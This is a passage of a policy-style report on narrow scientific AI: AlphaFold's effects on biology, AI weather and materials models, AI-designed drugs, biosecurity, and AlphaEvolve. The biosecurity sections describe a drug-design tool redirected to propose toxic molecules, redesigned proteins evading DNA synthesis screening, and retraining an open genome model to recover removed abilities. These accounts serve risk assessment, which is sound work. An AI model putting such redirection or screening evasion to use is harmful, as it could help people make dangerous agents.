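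Few other sciences have a large archive of measurements in a standard format, a cheap source of related data and a blind test. A government that wants an AlphaFold for another field may therefore have to pay for years of measurements first.

### Experiments continued at the same rate

In July 2021, DeepMind published 365,000 protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins. The rate of deposits barely changed, which suggests that predictions did not replace experiments. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period relied on data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. They also did not move far towards proteins that AlphaFold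 predicts badly, since the average confidence score for the proteins they studied fell by only one point.

One reason is that predictions made the experiments easier. Nearly three quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, that similar structure had to come from an earlier experiment. After AlphaFold's release, use of the technique rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no similar structure in the archive. By the end of the period, when researchers used it without a close experimental match and named their starting model, that model was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

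Another possible explanation, also from Hill and Stein, is that structural biologists, many of whom have permanent posts, prefer to continue the work they trained for. Leading journals still publish the new structures at about the same rate, which suggests that other scientists value them. But this evidence is fairly weak, because structural biologists presumably review many of those papers.

AlphaFold had a clearer effect on researchers who use protein structures but don't determine them. Before AlphaFold, about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein compared research on these proteins with research on the rest, for which AlphaFold's predictions provided much more new information. They counted papers on subjects such as a protein's function or its role in disease, and excluded papers that report structures. Papers about proteins without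 an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers about those with one, and the relative increase had reached 35 to 40% by 2024.

Andrea Pauli's team, for example, knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and they then ran further experiments to validate the idea.

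The 16 to 25% figure is relative, so it would rise even if biologists only moved from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones without doing more research in total. The study is therefore better evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study than that it sped up biology overall.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. Hill and Stein think the more plausible explanation is that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Researchers must first show what the protein does in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. Jones's model describes this kind of bottleneck, and the new basic research may gradually ease it. Another possible explanation is that most useful drug targets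 already had structures, but approved drugs act on only about 15% of the roughly 4,500 proteins that drugs might be able to target.

### Why users can gain when the total stays flat

A study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, seems to contradict the flat rate of experiments. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2, judged by citations, with other structural biologists and with users of other recent advances in the field. They matched researchers on their earlier careers. AlphaFold 2 users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher, and their structures tended to be less similar to known ones. Their published papers increased much less, by 2.5% for individual researchers and about 5% for laboratories.

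Both results can be true because AlphaFold's users are a minority. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) report that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the new structures in 2024. Suppose AlphaFold raised the output behind those papers by 45%. Out of every 100 structures, the users produced 20.5, and they would have produced about 14 without AlphaFold. The field's total would then be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in a series that fluctuates every quarter. The increase would be even smaller if users took equipment time and grants that other laboratories would have used, as they may have.

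AlphaFold probably doesn't account for all of the 45%. Research cited by Hill and Stein found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, and these biologists might have submitted more structures anyway. Matching people on their past output helps, but it can't account for a laboratory that has just won a large grant and is about to start several projects that will all cite AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they cannot rule out such differences. Google DeepMind also supported the Innovation Growth Lab's study, although the lab states that it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

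The study's results for applied research were mixed. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as ordinary structural biology papers, but the researchers who used AlphaFold saw no such increase across their work. Patents were 23 to 34% more likely to cite AlphaFold-linked research, but other recent advances in structural biology had similar effects. *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (Richardson, 2026) suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, and that AlphaFold 2 covers only a small part of the work that leads to a drug.

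### Whether prediction widens or narrows research

Sun and colleagues found signs that AlphaFold 2 has drawn scientists towards less familiar proteins, even though it was trained on past discoveries. They sorted the proteins in the Protein Data Bank into groups with similar sequences, and counted a new structure as novel if the archive had contained nothing from its group a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. Most of the change came from papers that cite AlphaFold and from proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence. Researchers who used structural knowledge also gave more attention to human genes that had been neglected.

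The concentration among papers citing AlphaFold is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers who choose an unfamiliar protein have the most reason to use AlphaFold because they have little else to start from, so novel projects would cite it more often even if it had changed nobody's choice of protein. The halt in the overall decline does not have this problem, but it coincided with laboratories reopening after the pandemic and the appearance of other AI models of proteins, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

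Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with usable confidence. After the release, further structures of already-solved proteins rose by 64% for proteins with full coverage relative to those with none. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and the proteins that researchers did solve for the first time were more often close relatives of solved ones. Structures with new folds became less common. Mohnen and Gans worry that later AI models will therefore have more but less varied data to learn from.

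Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time, whereas Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones in the same years. If AlphaFold encouraged work on all unfamiliar proteins, that effect would not show up in Mohnen and Gans's comparison. The difference in method doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no rise. Both papers are recent drafts, and it is too early to say whether AlphaFold has broadened or narrowed structural biology.

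The best-known evidence of narrowing, mentioned earlier, covers many kinds of AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find 310,957 papers that applied AI in six natural sciences. Another model converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers then took many random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest point. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

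AI papers made up only 0.75% of all the papers in the data, so this does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Some of the difference may come from vocabulary, since papers that mention neural networks will look somewhat alike whatever they study. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the methods they found, such as principal component analysis, are used to find patterns in existing data, whereas AlphaFold 2 provided information about proteins that nobody had measured.

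To tell such tools apart, Sun and colleagues suggest dividing a project's chance of success with the tool by its chance without it, then checking how this ratio changes as projects move further from existing knowledge. If a tool raises the chance from 50% to 60% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 20% for an unfamiliar one, the ratios are 1.2 and 2, so the unfamiliar protein becomes relatively more attractive. A tool that helped only with familiar proteins would have the opposite effect. A funder could estimate these ratios before deciding which tools to support.

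### Weather, where every forecast gets tested

A weather forecast is useful as soon as it is finished, so a better model can have an effect without years of further research. Traditional forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. AI models instead learn from decades of weather data how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

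GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts from the two most recent states of the atmosphere and a pattern of random noise, and refines the noise into a plausible state 12 hours later. It repeats this until it has a 15-day forecast. Different noise produces a different forecast, so running it many times gives an estimate of how likely each outcome is. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price and colleagues compared it with the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They trained GenCast on data up to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead.

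ECMWF put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside the physics-based one, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. In July it added a version that produces many possible forecasts. Google released WeatherNext 2, a faster successor to GenCast, in November. In December the American weather agency NOAA began running AI models operationally. NOAA's main AI model uses about 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent, although the agency acknowledged that the first version was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

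NOAA could identify that weakness because satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the weather every day, everywhere a forecast covers. Forecasters can therefore compare the models continuously and keep the old one for cases where it is better. The AI models still depend on physics, because they were trained on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model, and each forecast usually starts from a similar combination.

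### Materials, where few predictions get tested

GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, predicts whether a crystal would be stable, meaning that its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. The developers generated candidates from known crystals by methods such as swapping one element for another. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate, a slower physics calculation checked the promising ones, and the developers used the results to train the network further. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million new structures, of which they judged about 380,000 to be the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

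The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and many contained radioactive elements so scarce that nobody is likely to build anything with them. Cheetham and Seshadri also preferred to call the entries "compounds" rather than "materials", because "materials" implies a use.

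The physics calculation that checked GNoME's candidates is itself a prediction. It assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but in a real sample the elements may be mixed at random, or the compound may never form. Stability also does not indicate whether a compound conducts electricity well or can survive in a battery. The list may still save time for a chemist searching for a compound with a particular property, but its length is a poor measure of progress. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory, has tried to make some predicted compounds, and chemists have disputed how many of the results were new.

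*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a much-quoted working paper by a doctoral student at MIT, should not count as evidence in either direction. It claimed in 2024 that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal.

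### The risks of predictive systems

For most predictive systems, error is the most serious of the four risks, and it depends heavily on how soon somebody checks the answer. Forecasters discover a wrong forecast within days, but a mistaken entry in a list of crystals can remain until somebody tries to make the compound. Good average accuracy can also hide failures in rare cases. In 2025 a group led by Pedram Hassanzadeh at the University of Chicago removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI weather model, and found that the model then consistently underestimated such storms. Weather agencies therefore have good reason to keep running physics-based models, especially as the climate changes.

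Misuse risk depends on what a system predicts. An AI weather model gives an attacker little beyond what public forecasts provide. Protein structures are more sensitive, and DeepMind left viral proteins out of its public database for safety reasons, according to Hill and Stein. This precaution was limited because DeepMind had also published the code, so anyone able to run it could predict a viral protein. But turning a structure into a weapon, like turning one into a drug, would still take a lot of laboratory work. The danger increases when somebody connects a predictor to a program that designs molecules, because people can use a model that predicts toxicity to select poisons as well as to avoid them.

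The risk of losing control of AlphaFold 2, GenCast or GNoME is close to zero, because they calculate an answer and stop. The risk that such systems speed up AI development is also low, since better forecasts and protein structures do very little to improve AI. Materials models might be an exception because they could identify better materials for computer chips, but manufacturers would need years to test a new material and adapt their factories to use it.

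## Systems that design molecules, proteins and genomes

A generative design model proposes molecules that might have a property a researcher wants, such as binding to a particular protein. Millions of molecules might satisfy the request, so the model can give a new answer each time it runs, whereas a model that predicts protein structure usually has one main structure to find for each protein. Chemists use generative design models to look for medicines. The same models can propose harmful molecules, and no other kind of narrow AI has raised as much concern about misuse.

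### How a model produces a new design

RFdiffusion, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, designs proteins by diffusion, the technique that GenCast uses for weather. Its developers started with a network that already predicted protein structures. They randomly moved the amino acids in known structures from the Protein Data Bank and trained the network to recover the originals. To design a protein, a researcher gives the network randomly placed amino acids, which it repeatedly moves a little closer to a realistic protein structure until they form a complete chain. The researcher can hold another protein in place throughout, so that the new one takes a shape that fits against it.

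This produces only a shape. Another program chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. The researchers then run AlphaFold 2 on the sequence and discard the design if the predicted structure doesn't match the shape. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson et al., 2023) reports laboratory tests of up to 95 designs for each of five target proteins. About 19% of the designs bound to their targets, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier physics-based method. But about four out of five failed in the laboratory after passing the computer's checks. AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion learned from the same archive, so they may well make the same mistakes.

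Genome language models work more like ChatGPT. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA from the letters before it, using about nine trillion letters from across the tree of life. Repeating the prediction many times produces a new stretch of DNA, which can be as long as a small genome. Evo 2 can also help predict which mutations are harmful. A mutation that makes a gene much less probable under the model is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. But a probable sequence may not work, and biologists have to make the DNA and put it into a cell to find out.

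For small-molecule drugs, too, generating a candidate costs almost nothing compared with evaluating it, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The most accurate calculations of how tightly a molecule binds can take tens of hours per comparison on a graphics processor. Running them for one series of 10,000 related compounds would have cost about $160,000. Researchers could find about three quarters of the best 100 for under $10,000 by letting a machine-learning program choose which 6% of the compounds to run the calculations on.

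A drug also needs more than tight binding. MRTX1133, which chemists developed using crystal structures, binds extremely tightly to a mutant protein that drives many pancreatic cancers, but its developer ended the first clinical study early. The trade press reported that the drug's behaviour in patients' bodies had been too variable. No generative model currently predicts such behaviour well enough to replace the trial.

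### Rentosertib

The best-documented test of an AI-designed drug is that of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. One AI system searched biological data for a protein to target and selected TNIK, which relays signals that promote scarring. Another generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how these molecules attach to one point on TNIK and fill a deep pocket in it.

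Insilico's researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development in about 18 months. They finished the first human safety tests 30 months after starting the search for a target. *AI in Drug Discovery* says that the conventional route from a target to a Phase I trial often takes three to six years.

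In a phase 2a trial in China, 54 patients received rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules and 17 received a placebo. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that after 12 weeks this capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

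The difference of about 119 ml is encouraging but very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. Together, these give the difference a margin of error of roughly 125 ml either way, so the drug may have had no effect on lung function. The 60 mg schedule also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect. Seven of the 18 patients in that group had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and the investigators called for longer and larger trials.

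Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a placebo-controlled Phase III trial of rentosertib in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. In a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. AI may have saved a year or more at the beginning of the drug's development, but on that timeline the drug could not reach the market before about 2029.

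### Success rates and approvals

Phase I drug trials mainly test safety and dose, often in healthy people. Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test whether it works in a larger number of patients. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a 2024 analysis in which 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. Even fewer molecules had completed Phase II, and about 40% of those succeeded, close to the historical average.

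With only 24 molecules, the result is consistent with a true Phase I success rate anywhere between about 70% and 96%. Even the bottom of that range is above the historical figures, so the choice of projects could matter more than chance. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

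A more recent analysis reduces one source of bias by comparing AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, substantially above their peers. Their Phase II success rate was about the same as their peers', and too few had completed Phase III to judge. The comparison still can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of choosing easier targets, and Roland says most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target biologists already knew. Success rates across the whole industry did not change.

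AI may improve molecules more than it improves the choice of target, which would explain this pattern. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to leave the body too quickly, and Phase I reveals those faults. In Phase II, drugs often fail because blocking the target does not help the patient, however good the molecule is. If these rates hold, a company will get more medicines from each molecule it takes into trials but no more from each Phase II trial, and later trials cost much more than Phase I.

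Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's results suggested that its approach would not work well. It also reports that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after a setback with its lead drug.

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) still listed none in November. The nearest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Takeda tested it in nearly 3,000 patients, and about 70% of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that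 the pill completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate of an existing drug.

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug depends on the definition, and according to the tracker there is no agreed standard. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as the older pill it beat. Its approval would therefore be good evidence that computers can help chemists improve a molecule for a proven target, but weak evidence that computers can find new ways to treat disease.

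Some of the largest recent advances relied little on generative AI. Daraxonrasib acts on the RAS proteins, which chemists had struggled to block for decades. In a Phase III trial in pancreatic cancer, patients who took it lived a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.6 months for those who did not. The FDA approved it in August 2026. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the breakthroughs against RAS and three other difficult cancer targets to experiments and structural studies, supported by older kinds of computation.

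### Javorsky's argument about medicine

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, has made the fullest case that better design alone will not do much for medicine. Her *AI vs Cancer* reviews where AI helps cancer research and where technology companies' promises fall short. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her view that the complexity of biology, the quality of data and the industry's incentives limit cures more than a lack of intelligence does. She is arguing mainly against the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, but her argument applies equally to narrow design tools, because they contribute a particular kind of intelligence.

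Her examples of poor incentives are drugs that scientists could develop. Doctors have to use a new antibiotic sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so its maker sells few doses. Tanespimycin, a cancer drug, was difficult to produce and had little time left on its patent, so its developer could not justify investing more in it. If a program designed ten more antibiotics, their makers would face the same problem. Governments could change this by paying companies to keep a drug available instead of paying for each dose sold.

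The data problem is worse for cancer than it was for protein structure. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Measuring the contents of a cell usually kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and researchers can't watch the same cells evolve. Many old laboratory records are in formats that nobody knows how to clean up. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of the essay but thinks it underestimates how much the right algorithm would matter and how far away that algorithm is.

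Clinical trials are the most disputed part of the argument. Amodei has suggested that once AI designs better drugs, trials will become much faster, perhaps taking a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. She explains in Transformer's article that a trial measuring whether patients stay free of cancer for five years takes five years, however good the drug is.

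Both are partly right. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials would help with slow enrolment, which Roland names as a major reason why trials have been getting longer, but they wouldn't reduce the time each patient has to be followed. A blood test that reliably predicted survival would reduce that time, and AI might help find one, but researchers would need data from completed trials to show that it was reliable.

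Javorsky's institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so she has an interest in her conclusion, as Amodei has in his. The trial results so far fit her account better. They show gains where molecular design matters but none yet in Phase II, where many failures come from ignorance of biology. Design tools still matter, but they are worth more to a health system that also pays for better data and faster trials.

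### Evidence of dual use

Urbina and colleagues, who worked at a small drug company, had a program that designed medicines and used a model that predicts toxicity to avoid toxic molecules. For *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), they set it to seek toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that were predicted to be more toxic. They made none of them, and an unknown number would have been impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. The experiment showed how easily people could redirect a legitimate tool, but not that anyone could produce a new weapon.

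*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 assessment by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that existing biological tools could design relatively simple things, such as individual proteins, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. The committee thought the main obstacle was a shortage of data linking a virus's genome to complex properties, such as how easily it spreads, and recommended watching for new data sets that might remove that obstacle. The committee also stressed that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, which still takes skill, equipment and repeated testing.

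Six months later, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported the first working virus genomes written by AI. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025) describes tests of about 300 designs based on a well-studied natural virus with a very small genome. Sixteen of them produced viruses that could infect and kill bacteria but do not infect humans. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which is promising for treating infections. Because the designs were based on a natural virus, the result doesn't contradict the Academies, who were discussing design from scratch.

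The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category of concern, which is the 23% that the International AI Safety Report quotes. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anybody could download them. The ratings are based on expert judgement of what each tool could contribute, and they do not measure how often misuse would succeed. Still, the index shows that the concern is about a minority of tools. The other 44 included programs that would give an attacker much less help, and rules for biological AI could reasonably treat those programs differently.

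### Design tools compared with chatbots

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, drew an influential distinction between the dangers of narrow and general systems in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). On his account, large language models could help thousands of untrained people cause harm by explaining difficult procedures to them, but only harm that specialists can already cause. Biological design tools produce files that novices can't use, but they could raise the worst possible harm because they might enable experts to create something more dangerous than anything found in nature.

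The two problems call for different safeguards. If the problem is access, a chatbot's developer can monitor how people use it and train it to refuse dangerous requests. If the problem is the severity of the worst case, even a few skilled users matter. Dangerous requests are also harder to refuse, because the technical specifications a design tool receives may look the same whatever the user intends.

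Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the first half of Sandbrink's distinction in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting several laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

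So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists in mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit, and the models have improved a great deal since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

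Sandbrink's account of language models was mostly about novices, but Anthropic's assessment of a newer model suggests that they could also help capable groups. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, concludes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it also judges that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping people to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the developer's judgement of its own product, and it concerns a version the public cannot use.

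By 2026, general-purpose systems could apparently help experts as well as beginners, while design tools still mainly helped experts. An agent can also run design tools for its user and interpret their output, much as ChemCrow does with chemical software. That would give less skilled people access to tools that used to require a specialist. A design tool on its own is probably less dangerous than a general model of similar quality without safeguards, because its user has to supply everything else. In practice, design tools compare less favourably, because leading chatbots have refusals and monitoring and most design tools have neither. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

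### Safeguards and the case for open release

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the developers of Evo 2 did with viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This affects legitimate users relatively little if they work on other organisms, and it also helps prevent the model from producing harmful sequences by accident. But Evo 2 is open, so other people can train it further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained it on some data of the kind that had been left out and found that it recovered part of the missing ability. On one test of predicting a dangerous property, however, the retrained model did only slightly better than guessing. Withholding data therefore makes misuse harder without preventing it, and it works best if the most sensitive data are also hard to obtain.

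Managed access keeps a model on the developer's computers or gives it only to approved users. The developer can then check who is asking, keep records and withdraw access, none of which is possible after an open release. Managed access can delay the spread of a capability, but probably only by months when the method and training data are both public. When Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, researchers could use it only through a website with strict limits, and many complained that they could not check or build on the work. DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics the weights on request. By then, other groups had built open models of similar accuracy.

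DNA synthesis screening happens later, when somebody tries to physically make a design. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and ask questions if they find a match. This protects against designs from any source, whether an AI model or a textbook. But similarity to a known danger is an imperfect guide to function, and design models can produce proteins that look unfamiliar but may work in the same way as known dangerous ones.

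Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used open design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the screening programs missed many of them. The researchers then worked privately with the programs' makers on a fix before publishing. The improved programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to keep their function. The team made none of the proteins, so the estimates of both the original weakness and the improvement depend on computer predictions of which versions would work.

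The remaining 3% matters less than the customers whom nobody screens. Screening has been largely voluntary, so a company that skips it saves money and may attract the buyers others refuse. Requiring screening by law would close that gap more effectively than improving the software further. Devices that let laboratories make their own DNA would need similar controls.

Many scientists who build design tools want to keep most of them open. In 2024 more than a hundred protein designers signed a statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*, which argued that the benefits of current tools far outweigh the potential for harm. The signers promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Open release lets other scientists find errors and adapt a model to neglected diseases, and it gives laboratories in poorer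 countries the same tools as rich companies. Defenders also need open tools. Wittmann and colleagues used open software to find and repair the weakness in screening, and open design models help researchers develop vaccines and antibody treatments.

The strongest reply is that an open release can't be undone. If developers discover a dangerous ability in a design model after others have copied it, they can't remove it from those copies, whereas a chatbot's developer can correct such a problem overnight. The argument for openness also depends on physical production remaining difficult, and better laboratory automation may make it easier. The index puts fewer than a quarter of leading tools in its highest category, so restricting only those seems better than restricting all of them or none. The others could remain open, with mandatory DNA screening as protection in case some were misclassified.

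### The risks of design systems

Misuse is the most serious of the four risks for these systems, though the risk varies widely between them. A program that improves enzymes for washing powder carries little risk, while a model that could optimise the dangerous properties of viruses would carry the most. Narrowness provides little protection, because the harmful uses are in the same domain as the useful ones. The main protection at present is that an attacker would still need skill, materials and testing.

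The risk from errors is moderate. Researchers expect most designs to fail and test them before use, so a bad design usually wastes time and money rather than killing anyone. Drug regulators also check new drugs. A mistake about a designed virus or bacterium could be more serious than one about a pill, because an organism that escapes can reproduce. Researchers therefore need to contain new ones until they understand them.

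The models themselves pose very little risk of loss of control, as with predictive systems. An agent that chose its own targets, ran a design model and ordered the DNA would be riskier, but most of the added risk would come from the agent. The risk that design models speed up AI development is also about as low as for protein predictors.

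## Systems that search for algorithms, chip layouts and proofs

A computer can test a program, a mathematical proof or a rough chip layout by itself, often within seconds, whereas a biologist who designs a protein has to make it before finding out whether it works. An AI system can therefore propose candidates, score them with an automatic checker, keep the best, propose changes to those, and repeat. The search can succeed even if nearly all of the proposals are bad, because testing each one takes only a little computing time.

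### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that pairs Gemini with a checker, runs this loop on computer programs. The user sets the goal, and the system searches for a method (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and writes a scoring function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers. Suppose the task is to draw as many links as possible between 50 points without creating a closed loop of three or four links. The scoring function would run the candidate, check the resulting network for forbidden loops, and return the number of links if it found none.

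Each round starts with an earlier program from AlphaEvolve's database and a few others that scored well. AlphaEvolve puts them into a prompt, with their scores and any advice from the user, and Gemini replies with edits, each made up of some existing lines and the lines that should replace them. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program on easy tests and then, if it does well enough, on harder ones. It stores the program and its score in the database so that later rounds can build on the program. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a slower, stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

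AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, could rewrite only 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to write programs that search for a solution rather than construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. A single slow request to a language model can therefore lead to millions of attempts that each take little compute.

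### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly when they train or run a neural network. Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4×4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. Cleverer methods replace some multiplications with additions. A simple example is multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, where i is the square root of −1. The product has a real part ac − bd and an imaginary part ad + bc, which seems to require four multiplications. But ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three are enough: ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d).

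In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is divided into four 2×2 blocks that are treated as single entries. Multiplying the matrices then takes seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, or 49 in total. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. According to a footnote by Novikov and colleagues, quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they do not work on blocks and so cannot be used repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

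Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the general form of a reusable method. With 48 multiplications, it is

AB = L1(A)R1(B)P1 + L2(A)R2(B)P2 + … + L48(A)R48(B)P48

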